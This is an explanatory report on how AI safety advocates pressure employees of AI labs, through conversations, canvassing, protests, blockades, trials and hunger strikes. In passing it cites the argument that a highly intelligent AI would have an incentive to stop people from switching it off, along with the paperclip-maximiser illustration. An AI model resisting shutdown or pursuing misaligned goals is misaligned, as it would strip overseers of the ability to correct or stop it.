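# Social pressure and confrontation in AI safety advocacy: approaching, criticising and shaming people who work at AI labs

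## Why do AI safety advocates put pressure on lab employees?

Some AI safety advocates try to slow or redirect the development of advanced AI by putting pressure on the people who build it. They write to the staff of AI companies, talk to them outside their offices, march, fast, block doors, criticise the companies in public and sometimes call on others to shame or avoid anyone who works there. In this debate, a lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and a lab employee is anyone on its staff. The practice is recent. PauseAI, the oldest of the four groups most involved, began in May 2023 and held its first protest outside a Microsoft lobbying office in Brussels (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

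### What the advocates fear

Advocates fear superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. Developers train AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and advocates argue that nobody knows how to make sure the resulting goals match human ones. They argue that a system with the wrong goals and enough ability to outmanoeuvre people would pursue those goals even if doing so harmed people. Morgan (2026) recounts the standard illustration, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a powerful AI given the task of making as many paperclips as possible eliminates humanity in the process. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *March to Stop Superintelligence*, written by the organisers of a march in Washington, states that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques.

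Experts disagree about how likely this is, and some worry more about people misusing AI for war or to spread disease. But the labs have also acknowledged the risk. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind publicly ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2026 Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks to humanity, according to a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva republished as *Pull the plug*.

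Advocates usually distinguish capabilities work, which makes AI models more powerful, from safety work, which is meant to keep models under control or harmless. People do safety work both inside and outside the labs. Much of the argument about lab employees is about whether a safety job at a lab helps to prevent the catastrophe or makes a company that is bringing it closer look responsible.

### Where employees' leverage comes from

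Belfield (2020) argued in *Activism by the AI Community* that staff can change what an AI company does. The paper uses a definition from labour economics, which treats bargaining power as the ability to inflict losses on the other side for failing to agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own. AI researchers had strong bargaining power by this definition, because companies struggled to replace them and could not keep going with minimal staff, while a researcher who quit could find a similarly well-paid job elsewhere. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Firms that sell to the public, like Google, also had reason to fear consumers' reactions when staff took a dispute to the press. But few tech workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements kept many of them quiet even after they left.

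Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, made much the same point in a 2019 interview that Belfield quotes, advising researchers to "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply. Some apparently did, since 16% of people working in AI in a small British survey that Belfield cites had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers in general.

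Belfield did not assume that employees' leverage would last. Universities were producing more AI graduates, and unless demand grew as fast, each employee would become easier to replace. Newcomers might also lack the shared culture that had made earlier researchers willing to act together. The 2020 argument relied on AI talent being scarce, so it needs to be checked against the current labour market. It was also always stronger for senior researchers than for employees who were easy to replace.

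Lab employees' leverage is of little use to advocates if the employees don't share their concerns. Some employees do share them. According to PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, the group's chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers spent years in the industry before leaving over the direction of AI. Researchers have also resigned from Anthropic with public warnings. These cases don't show how many employees feel the same way.

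Advocates have in mind the precedent of Google in 2018. In March, news broke that the company was involved in Project Maven, an AI project of the US Department of Defense. About 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it in April, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. Staff then organised against Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, which Google eventually cancelled. In November, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment, and their protest helped end forced arbitration for full-time workers. Other efforts were less successful. Belfield lists the letters that workers at several companies wrote against contracts with US immigration and border agencies among the disputes still unresolved.

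These victories are a weaker guide for AI safety advocates than they seem. Google could drop Maven without changing its core business, but a lab that stopped training more powerful models would be giving up its main work. The Google organisers were also recruiting their own colleagues, while advocates standing outside a lab don't work with the people they approach.

*$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) examines worker actions at Google and Microsoft, using American newspaper reports from the late 1980s to March 2025. A search returned 11,859 articles, of which 154 were relevant, and these described 153 actions. Anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22% of the actions. The most common grievance was the working environment, including pay and benefits, at 28%, while war and Palestine together accounted for 14%.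 Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell.

Abdalla also argues that companies now give in to staff pressure less often, because they retaliate against activists and sign contracts that bar them from cancelling in response to such pressure. If that is right, the Maven episode may be hard to repeat. The newspaper count cannot confirm it because it covers what workers did, not whether they succeeded. Abdalla acknowledges that even the fall in reported actions could reflect editors' choices.

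In a second part of the study, current and recent Google and Microsoft staff who had taken part in activism ranked 37 possible actions by risk and impact. They judged resigning in protest to be far more effective than resigning quietly and only slightly riskier, and they rated strikes and disruptive workplace protests high in both risk and impact. Only five people completed the full ranking, so it reflects the opinions of a few experienced activists.

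### The inside game, and why some gave up on it

For years, most people worried about AI catastrophe would not have considered picketing a lab. They preferred the "inside game" of seeking influence through jobs and private relations with labs and governments to the "outside game" of public pressure. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, gives a strategic reason for this preference: insiders feared that public attention would set off the race they wanted to prevent. The fear had some basis, since Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which brought the warning to a wide audience, was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI.

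Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the inside game with the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute, parts of the EU's AI Act and a larger share of the labs' computing power for safety research. The Trump administration later rescinded the executive order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its Act.

It also produced a small community in which campaigners, funders and lab staff all knew one another. Effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good, supplied early AI safety research with much of its money and talent, and leading figures in the field still share its donors and speak at its conferences. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared the situation to one in which people deeply concerned about climate change had founded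 the three biggest oil companies, and suggested that something would seem to have gone wrong. Such close ties make it easy to speak privately to a lab employee and awkward to denounce one.

Those who turned to protest had lost patience for several reasons. They suspected labs of "safetywashing", or using the good reputation of their safety researchers while building ever more powerful models. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who came from environmental policy, complained to Transformer that some in the community still sorted AI companies into good guys and bad guys when all of them were in the same race. Another reason was political spending. In August 2025, a network of political funds called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry, with backers including OpenAI's Greg Brockman. PauseAI's organisers write in *Existential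 AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that clear arguments and detailed policy proposals already exist, but there is still no pause.

Some advocates who were impatient with the labs also became impatient with the community around them. In February 2025 a Stop AI protester climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker, Neil Buddy Shah, a murderer. Shah chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that the protester also insulted the audience.

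The commentator Anton Leicht is among those who doubt that the turn outward is wise. He argues that the field's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could squander both. Even if a mass movement is justified, it need not put pressure on employees. It can target legislators instead, as much of PauseAI's campaigning does.

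### Four groups and the law

The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht. According to PauseAI's *Values*, the group wants to halt frontier AI development worldwide until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. It rejects lawbreaking, and its *Protesters Code of Conduct* requires anyone who joins its demonstrations to comply with all applicable laws.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started Stop AI in 2024 to seek a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people at most cognitive tasks). The group calls itself a "non-violent civil resistance organization" and favours civil disobedience, chiefly blocking the entrance to OpenAI.

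Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, organises Stop the AI Race, which asks for a conditional pause. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) reproduces the group's demand that every major lab's chief executive commit to stop developing frontier models if all the other major labs credibly do the same. The group protests by marching from one lab's office to the next, and its demand leaves open whether it would ever accept lawbreaking.

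A former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion set up Pull the Plug, a British group, in late 2025. The group wants citizens' assemblies with binding power over how AI develops, and it advocates direct action, such as disrupting industry dinners. Pull The Plug's *About Us* commits the group to non-violence but not to staying within the law.

PauseAI and Stop AI split over whether to break the law. Kirchner and Reichstadter had belonged to PauseAI, but Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, removed them when they pressed for illegal protest ("I kicked them out," she told Goldman). Both men have since left Stop AI too. PauseAI has easier relations with Pull the Plug. The two groups marched together in London in early 2026, and PauseAI's *March Against the Machines* advertised the march as "nonviolent, legal, and liaised with the police".

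### From a conversation to a cold shoulder

The tactics range from talking privately with employees to ending friendships with them. The table orders the tactics roughly by how severely they affect an individual employee.

| Tactic | What the advocate does | What it costs the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Private conversation | Writes or talks to an employee about AI risk; when the employee has not asked for the talk, this is cold canvassing | A little time, perhaps some discomfort |
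| Leaflet | Hands staff a printed argument as they come and go | Almost nothing |
| Public criticism | Objects in public to a company or to something it did | An indirect loss, through the employer's reputation |
| Protest | Marches, chants or fasts outside the office | Exposure to accusation on the way to work |
| Blockade | Obstructs the entrance | Access to the workplace, for a time |
| Shaming | Publicly condemns a named person | Personal reputation |
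| Shunning | Withholds friendship, invitations or professional standing because of where someone works | Relationships and prospects |

A tactic is confrontational if it does its target social, reputational or practical harm, as a hostile chant does but a polite leaflet doesn't. How harsh a tactic is doesn't depend on whether it is legal. A blockade usually breaks the law but may last only a few hours and need not single anyone out, while shunning someone is legal and can last for years. A group that promises to obey the law may therefore still treat individuals harshly, and PauseAI has additional rules on this. Its protesters pledge to avoid verbal aggression and derogatory remarks, and its *Code of Conduct* forbids intimidation, stalking and singling people out for ridicule at its events and in its online forums.

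None of the four groups endorses threats or violence. After an attacker threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", as Transformer reported. Pull the Plug describes itself as non-violent. Stop the AI Race asks executives for a public promise, and its March 2026 demonstration consisted of signs and speeches. A Stop AI organiser wrote in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that the group refuses to work with activists whose plans are not peaceful. In November 2025, Stop AI co-founder Kirchner allegedly assaulted a fellow member and renounced non-violence. The group denounced his conduct and warned the authorities and the AI companies that he might be dangerous.

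## How have advocates approached employees one to one?

The best record of one-to-one conversations about AI risk comes from paid research interviews held a year before PauseAI's first protest. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, spoke to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates asked what they expected from AI, but also gave them reasons to worry about it and discussed their replies. Advocates have since tried to start similar conversations with lab employees who never agreed to one, but these attempts are much less well documented.

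### Interviews by appointment

Gates recruited people with a cold email that described a study of how productive AI researchers see their field, offered payment and gave sample questions about the benefits and risks of AI. The email did not mention AI safety. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied, and that this biased the sample towards sociable people who had time, liked to help or wanted the money.

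The conversations followed a loose script. Gates asked what the researchers worked on, what excited and worried them about AI, and when, if ever, AI would be able to replace all current human jobs. Gates then described an imaginary AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or running out of money. Gates suggested that such a system might still do harm if its goals did not quite match what its designers wanted, which researchers call the alignment problem. Gates then presented a second argument, that a highly intelligent system would have an incentive to stop people from switching it off. After each argument Gates asked what the researcher thought. Many of the interviews ended with Gates asking whether the researcher would consider working on alignment.

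Probably few of these people worked at AI labs. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of the 97 at random from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Those five were generally more senior people at specific organisations, as Gates explained in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), and had thought about alignment far more than the rest. Of the 97, 66 worked in academia, 21 in industry, seven in both and three at research institutes. Nearly 40% were PhD students. Fourteen worked for companies with more than 50,000 employees, which would include Google but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

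About three-quarters of the researchers said at some point that highly general AI would arrive eventually, though many expected it to take more than 50 years. Those who thought it would never arrive mostly could not see how the progress made so far would lead to it. Fifty-five people accepted the alignment argument at some point in the conversation, and 40 never did. Some objectors expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or expected testing to catch dangerous faults before release. Others replied that people's goals don't match perfectly either, or that a system could be safe without perfect alignment. Those who rejected the argument that an AI would have an incentive to avoid being switched off usually said that designers would not create such an incentive, or that humans or other AI systems would keep watch. Seventeen people worried more about misuse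 of AI than about AI with the wrong goals.

Some of these objections are out of date, since the interviews took place before ChatGPT came out. Opinion inside the labs has also changed. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Advocates are now much more likely to meet lab employees who already know the argument and partly agree with it.

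### Did the interviews change anyone's mind?

In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) reports emailing 86 of the participants five or six months after the interviews, and 82 replied. About half of the participants (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Nobody in that 15% had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

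These numbers are encouraging for advocates, but the participants judged the effect themselves and there was no comparison group. They were also asked only whether the effect on their beliefs had lasted, so a researcher who became more sceptical could truthfully have answered yes. The 86 people were probably the academic part of the project, which would leave out the five senior researchers whose situation was closest to that of lab staff.

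Gates also asked 58 people, near the end of the interview, whether they had changed their mind about anything, and 24 said yes. That share overstates the rate for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated. People who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49). Little else predicted who would be affected. Neither researchers' sympathy for the arguments before the follow-up nor their expectations about when advanced AI would arrive predicted it. Advocates therefore have little basis for choosing whom to approach by guessing who is persuadable.

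Academics and industry researchers were about equally sympathetic to the arguments, which gives some reason to think the results apply beyond universities. When Gates asked about working on alignment, researchers wanted to hear about specific projects close to their existing skills rather than general philosophical worries, which gave them nothing concrete to work on.

Arkose, a nonprofit that tried to draw experienced machine learning professionals into safety research, later ran the same kind of conversation on a larger scale. Between December 2023 and June 2025, its staff held one-to-one calls with 311 people, averaging 37 minutes. They explained catastrophic risks from AI, connected safety research to the person's expertise and suggested jobs or funding. To find participants, they wrote to between 200 and 500 people a week, and 2.3% responded. Of the participants who gave feedback straight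 after their first call, 78% said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only about half gave feedback, so those who said this were roughly two in five of everyone who had a call.

Arkose closed in 2025 because it could not raise money. Funders gave it almost no explanation, but it guessed that they might have feared that clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off AI safety. That worry applies even more to a stranger who approaches employees outside their office, without an appointment or a way to select people who want to talk.

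### Argument against social feedback

In June 2022, a few months after Gates's interviews, people in AI safety debated why so few of their colleagues in machine learning discussed advanced AI seriously, even though much had already been written about its dangers. Some blamed embarrassment. They argued that researchers who become worried about AI seldom tell colleagues, because the subject sounds like science fiction and the warning sounds like an attack on the field, so good conversations spread very slowly. They wanted worried people to speak bluntly and often until the subject stopped seeming strange.

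A former researcher at a big technology company's AI lab was more pessimistic, and argued that good arguments have little effect because most engineers and scientists decide which ethical problems are theirs by what the people around them approve or disapprove of. Raising AI safety over lunch was a faux pas at the lab because it distracted colleagues from their work, implied that the work was harmful and marked the speaker as part of an unpopular crowd. Yet many of the same colleagues would happily join a campus protest about pay inequality or diversity in hiring, because their friends cared about those issues.

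This was one person's experience, and it fits poorly with Gates's follow-up, in which half the participants reported a lasting effect from a conversation made up largely of arguments. But Gates didn't think the arguments alone explained the effect. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* compares the interviews to therapy, where the relationship between two people affects how open they are, whatever the merits of what is said. Gates came across as friendly, knew the technical material and had a post at Stanford, and suspected that an interviewer might need to belong to roughly the same world as the researcher. Gates thought older researchers with established careers would need more of a dialogue, because new ideas had to fit into the picture of the world they had already worked out.

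A related study of written arguments gives this some support. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* found that researchers liked a series of essays by Jacob Steinhardt best, followed by a talk by Gates and a piece by Sam Bowman. Steinhardt and Bowman are machine learning researchers. Researchers tended to dislike essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked for a philanthropic foundation. The materials also differed in style and difficulty, so the authors' standing may not explain the ranking.

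The 2026 letter also fits either explanation. Incidents involving AI models had by then alarmed many people in the industry and given researchers new evidence, but signing a letter is also much easier once hundreds of colleagues have signed it. The difference is important for advocates, because if social feedback matters most, a worried employee who talks to a colleague will achieve more than a stranger with a better argument.

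### "Please quit"

Some advocates have told employees to quit instead of opening a dialogue with them. *Do you work at an AI lab? Please quit*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, addresses staff at Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and other companies. Its author says that they are clever enough to see through their leaders' promises and warns that their consciences will torment them if they stay. The post includes a short resignation letter and an offer to help anyone who quits find another job. The author predicts that early leavers will look like heroes, as Geoffrey Hinton did after he left Google in 2023.

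The first reply came from a reader who put the chance that AI kills everyone above 50% but still disagreed. The reader argued that a company would probably replace anyone who quit with someone almost as good at capabilities work who cared less about the danger, and that humanity might do better if worried employees stayed until many of them could together press their bosses for a pause. The author proposed a strike. The reader answered that employees who went on strike right away would lose their jobs, though a strike in a year or two might achieve something. The author doubted that a company would dare to fire expensive researchers with the press watching, and recommended forming a union. The reader liked the idea but feared that a union would put salaries ahead of survival.

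Another reader objected to the tone, saying the post assumes that employees already know they are doing wrong and are lying to themselves, which is often false. The reader compared it to a missionary telling an atheist that he secretly believes in God, or an atheist telling a Christian that she stays in the church for comfort. Both listeners would be irritated and learn nothing. The criticism would hold even if quitting were the right decision, because someone accused of self-deception has to defend their honesty before they can think about their job.

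Nobody in the exchange reported having quit. Unlike Gates's interviews, the post did not let its author hear why a particular employee had stayed. An employee doing safety work, one who thinks the danger is small and one who is afraid of losing an income would each need a different conversation.

### At the office door

Advocates who canvass outside a lab can hear those reasons from employees who stop to talk. The simplest way to canvass is to hand out leaflets. Volunteers who have leafleted the general public for PauseAI say that people dislike leaflets but become more interested when they hear the subject is AI. In their experience, between a quarter and a half of passers-by are open to the argument about extinction or have already heard of it, while others pay more attention to unemployment, deepfakes or military uses. These are estimates from memory, and they describe the public rather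 than lab employees. A lab employee learns little from a leaflet saying that AI may be dangerous, so its main use outside a lab is probably to start a conversation.

A few advocates have stationed themselves at an entrance for longer. In September 2025, Stop AI co-founder Guido Reichstadter set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's San Francisco office for a hunger strike and called on its "management, directors, and employees" to stop, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). In July 2026, after a march past several labs, Stop the AI Race announced it would be at Anthropic's headquarters every day until its demands were met.

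The Los Angeles Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs* describes one of those days. A large black flag with the group's name flew outside while workers walked in and out. One protester, Hunter Glenn, was a copywriter who had lost his job soon after his company began using AI tools and who worried even more about AI's threat to civilisation. Trazzi, the group's founder, told the newspaper that the companies were not evil and that the problem was the race between them. This message is easier to hear from a stranger than an accusation, because an employee can agree with it without condemning colleagues. The article does not report any conversation between a protester and an employee.

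There is also little evidence on how employees react. An employee who walks past without stopping may disagree with the protesters, be late for a meeting, or fear that a manager will see a photograph of the encounter. Employees who agree with the protesters have more reason than most to fear this.

A search found no count of how many employees Stop the AI Race approached or how many stopped, no record of what they said, and no report of how long the daily presence lasted. *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (Trazzi, 2026), a series of public posts from March to September 2026, gives expected numbers for marches and invites AI company employees to join one, but does not mention the daily presence. The group may have kept private notes, but without a published count, outsiders cannot tell whether the daily presence led to dozens of serious conversations or almost none.

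Volunteers could fairly easily record how many people they greeted, how many talked for more than a minute and how many came back. In an online discussion of PauseAI's leafleting, one commenter warned anyone keeping such records never to write on the clipboard while the other person is talking. A worried employee who sees a stranger taking notes has good reason to leave.

### How a good canvassing conversation runs

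Political campaigners have a more developed method for talking to strangers, called deep canvassing. The Los Angeles LGBT Center developed it after Californians voted to ban same-sex marriage in 2008. The canvasser spends most of the conversation asking questions and usually follows four steps.

1. Ask for the person's opinion, often on a scale from zero to ten, and then ask why they chose that number.
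2. Listen to the answer and ask follow-up questions, without correcting or judging it.
3. Exchange experiences. The canvasser tells a short personal story that bears on the issue and asks for one in return.
4. Return to the opening question, talk through any remaining doubts and ask whether the number has changed.

Outside a lab, an advocate might start by asking how confident an employee is, out of ten, that the company could control a much more capable model. If the answer is six, it is useful to ask why it isn't nine. The advocate could then describe what first made them worry, and ask whether the employee has ever seen a model surprise the people who built it. That last question is harder to discuss at a lab than in doorstep canvassing, because a confidentiality agreement may cover the most relevant experiences. The advocate can avoid some of this difficulty by asking how the employee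 felt about the work instead of asking for technical details.

Two political scientists, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, have tested the method in field experiments. While preparing their own study, they found irregularities in a celebrated 2014 paper on canvassing about same-sex marriage, and the journal *Science* retracted it. Their own results therefore received close attention.

*Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) studied 501 voters in Miami who had filled in an opinion survey and later opened the door to a canvasser. The canvassers talked with some voters, chosen at random, for about ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people, and with the others about recycling. The researchers then surveyed both groups several times without mentioning the visit. Voters in the first group rated transgender people about 10 points more warmly on a scale of 0 to 100,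 and a difference remained three months later. Their support for a law against discrimination also rose, and the increase persisted after they were exposed to opposing arguments.

Later experiments found smaller effects. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman reported three trials with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. In the first, on unauthorised immigrants, some voters heard only arguments, while others had a similar conversation that also included a non-judgmental exchange of stories. Arguments alone had no detectable effect, but the conversations with stories moved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. The other two trials found effects of 0.08 and 0.04. A shift of 0.08 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

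### Why lab employees may be harder to move

An effect of that size can matter in an election, where canvassers reach thousands of voters and a few percentage points may decide the result. A lab has far fewer employees, and a slight change in how they feel is unlikely to alter what it builds. Advocates would need larger changes, or changes among the senior researchers a company cannot easily replace.

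Deep canvassing has also mostly dealt with a different subject, prejudice against a group of people, and its stories work at least partly by helping a voter see that group's experiences. No one has lived through human extinction, so advocates have no such experiences to describe. Advocates and researchers often disagree about technical predictions, such as whether testing would reveal a dangerous model before release. Exchanging personal experiences does not settle those disagreements, and the researcher may well know more about the technical questions than the canvasser does.

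A voter loses nothing by feeling warmer towards immigrants after a ten-minute doorstep conversation, but an employee who concludes that the company is endangering everyone may feel obliged to give up a very large salary, company shares and daily contact with friends. That gives employees an obvious motive to resist the conclusion, though its importance is easy to exaggerate. In the 2022 debate over slow-spreading conversations, some participants noted that researchers could discuss AI risk much more openly without coming close to leaving their jobs, and that many could find other good ones. An advocate who asks an employee to raise the matter with a colleague is also asking for much less than a resignation.

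The voters Broockman and Kalla studied were at home, where their neighbours could not hear them, but an employee at the office entrance may have a manager a few steps behind. If social feedback matters as much as the former lab researcher claimed, the entrance is one of the worst places to ask someone to reconsider their work. Advocates may do better to end a conversation there by inviting the employee to talk somewhere else.

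Lab employees may still be easier to reach than the voters in one respect. Many are already worried, as the July 2026 letter shows, so advocates may not need to change their beliefs. The harder task is to help a worried person decide what to do. Broockman and Kalla's experiments offer little guidance on that because they measured attitudes towards groups and policies.

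## How have protests outside lab offices addressed the staff?

Most protests outside AI labs have made demands of chief executives and governments and asked little of the staff. The clearest exceptions were in September 2025, when Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike at Anthropic and addressed its employees along with their bosses, and in September 2026, when marchers in San Francisco asked lab staff to leave their jobs. The labs have rarely answered protesters in public. Employees' views are harder to find out, because reporters have mostly quoted protesters, police and lawyers.

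| Date | Protest | Demand | Who was asked to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to February 2025 | Stop AI blocks OpenAI's entrance in San Francisco | Close OpenAI and permanently ban artificial general intelligence | OpenAI and the government |
| September 2025 | Reichstadter fasts for 30 days outside Anthropic in San Francisco | Stop the race to general intelligence | Chief executive Dario Amodei, managers, directors and employees |
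| September 2025 | Michaël Trazzi fasts outside Google DeepMind in London | No new frontier models if rival labs agree to the same | Chief executive Demis Hassabis |
| Early 2026 | About 300 people march past four company offices in London | Slow down | Companies and governments |
| March 2026 | Up to 200 people march past Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco | A public commitment to pause | Chief executives |
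| July 2026 | Between 200 and 400 people march past several San Francisco labs | A conditional pause | Chief executives |
| September 2026 | San Francisco march | Leave the labs | Employees |
| Autumn 2026 | Pull the Plug interrupts a dinner and a conference in London | Answers about how companies are building AI | Executives |
| 19 November 2026 | Over 100 people protest at Anthropic; police arrest about four | Ban AI that builds its own successors | Anthropic and other labs |
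| From 23 November 2026 | Elliot Callender fasts outside Anthropic | Stop self-improving AI, lobby for a treaty and warn users | Anthropic |

### Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI

Stop AI announced its first blockade of OpenAI for 21 October 2024. Its members planned to sit in front of the gate to the company's San Francisco office until police arrested them, and to return each time they were released until a court kept them in custody. The group claimed that a few people could easily stop the development of artificial general intelligence by repeatedly blocking the entrances of AI offices and data centres. One of the organisers thought that a few people at a gate could only annoy OpenAI and draw attention to it, and that stopping AI would take many other groups working to restrict the data, labour and hardware it depends on.

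The announcement also put the chance that such an AI would cause human extinction above 99%. One reader warned that few experts believe that figure, even among those who worry about AI, and that it would make the group easy to dismiss. The organiser broadly agreed. OpenAI's researchers were probably among those most likely to be put off, since many would know how far the figure was from their colleagues' views.

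In the best-known blockade, on 22 February 2025, Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the handles of OpenAI's front doors and sat down in front of them with several others. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026), OpenAI called 911 and asked for the protesters to be removed. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, but they refused. Golden Gate Xpress reported that police arrested three of the five people at the entrance and then cut the chain with bolt cutters.

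The blockade took place on a Saturday, when OpenAI's offices were closed, according to KQED. That made it easier on the staff, but few of them can have heard the protesters. Sam Kirchner, Stop AI's other co-founder, told the crowd through a bullhorn that the company should not exist, and invited anyone who objected to its work to join. In an interview at the protest, he said OpenAI was "literally building Skynet", the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

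The protest gave any employee who shared some of these fears little to act on. The group wanted OpenAI to close and the government to ban artificial general intelligence, and no individual employee could bring about either. On the spot, an employee could only have sat down with the protesters and risked arrest outside their own office.

### What the courts decided

Prosecutors charged Reichstadter, Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn with trespassing and other misdemeanours. None of the three denied blocking the doors. They wanted a jury to hear about the risk of extinction and planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses illegal conduct meant to prevent a more serious harm. Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years, believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. "Imagine if you believed that," she told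 reporters, and asked what they would do.

The planned defence led Stop AI to confront Sam Altman in public. In November 2025 a member of the defence team served him with a subpoena to testify while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. Reichstadter wanted Altman to admit under oath that he was knowingly endangering humanity. Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw the subpoena out, and a judge quashed it in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Kaufmyn hoped to have it reissued.

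She was the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. Kirchner had missed a hearing in November 2025, and a judge had issued a warrant for his arrest. Reichstadter had gone back to OpenAI in December despite a court order to stay away, and police had arrested him again.

In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had testified for her. Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans". Her lawyer told Gazetteer SF that the judge had dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment issues (*Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she expected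 to serve seven, and was ordered to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She went to jail on 14 August.

District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the jury had rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety to achieve their goals. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who founded an AI safety nonprofit, thought Kaufmyn might go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk", according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*.

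The verdict does not show what the jurors thought about AI. They could have accepted all of Russell's testimony and still doubted that chaining the doors of a closed office would prevent a catastrophe, especially since the police had offered the protesters a lawful place to stand a few feet away.

Stop AI had hoped that a successful necessity defence would let it keep blocking OpenAI. Even an acquittal would not have guaranteed that, because one jury's verdict does not bind the next. Reichstadter said the blockades had drawn attention around the world, but only one news outlet came to the press conference on the morning Kaufmyn's trial began. Her jail term attracted much more interest. Before it started, she told the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to "regain your humanity", which IBTimes UK used as a headline (*Regain Your Humanity*, 2026).

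Kaufmyn also said that Stop AI was turning its attention from AI executives to San Francisco's legislators, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". Stop AI had done more than any other group to obstruct a lab's entrance, but it had never made much of an appeal to the people who worked there, and it was now moving its protests to City Hall.

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

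Reichstadter asked more of employees during his hunger strike. He sat by Anthropic's entrance from 1 September 2025, taking only vitamins and electrolytes, beside a chalkboard showing the day of the strike. Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, quotes the post in which he called on managers, directors and employees to stop their "reckless actions" at once and to help repair the harm already done. He wanted Amodei to meet him, acknowledge that AI could threaten human existence, and call for an end to its development.

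A few days later Trazzi began his own fast outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters. According to a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, he demanded that Hassabis publicly promise to release no new frontier models if rival labs made similar commitments. Only Hassabis could make that promise, though employees could support it. Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, later marched for a similar conditional pause.

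Neither company responded. Reports differ on how long Trazzi's strike lasted, but it ended before Reichstadter's. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down".

In a post that The San Francisco Standard quoted, he explained the strike by writing, "We are in an emergency," and "Let us act as if this emergency is real." Two months after the strike, he said that everyone who understood the threat had a responsibility to take non-violent direct action. By that standard, employees who already believe AI could kill everyone have a responsibility to act too. Instead, they walk past a man who has given up food over a danger they also believe in, and go in to work on AI.

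A fast makes that point well because it is hard to endure. Someone on their twentieth day without food almost certainly believes their own warning of imminent extinction, whereas someone who only voices the warning may not. But sincerity is not evidence that the striker is right. An employee who thinks Anthropic can keep its models under control learns nothing from the fast about whether it can. The fast is most likely to move people who already agree with the striker and have not acted.

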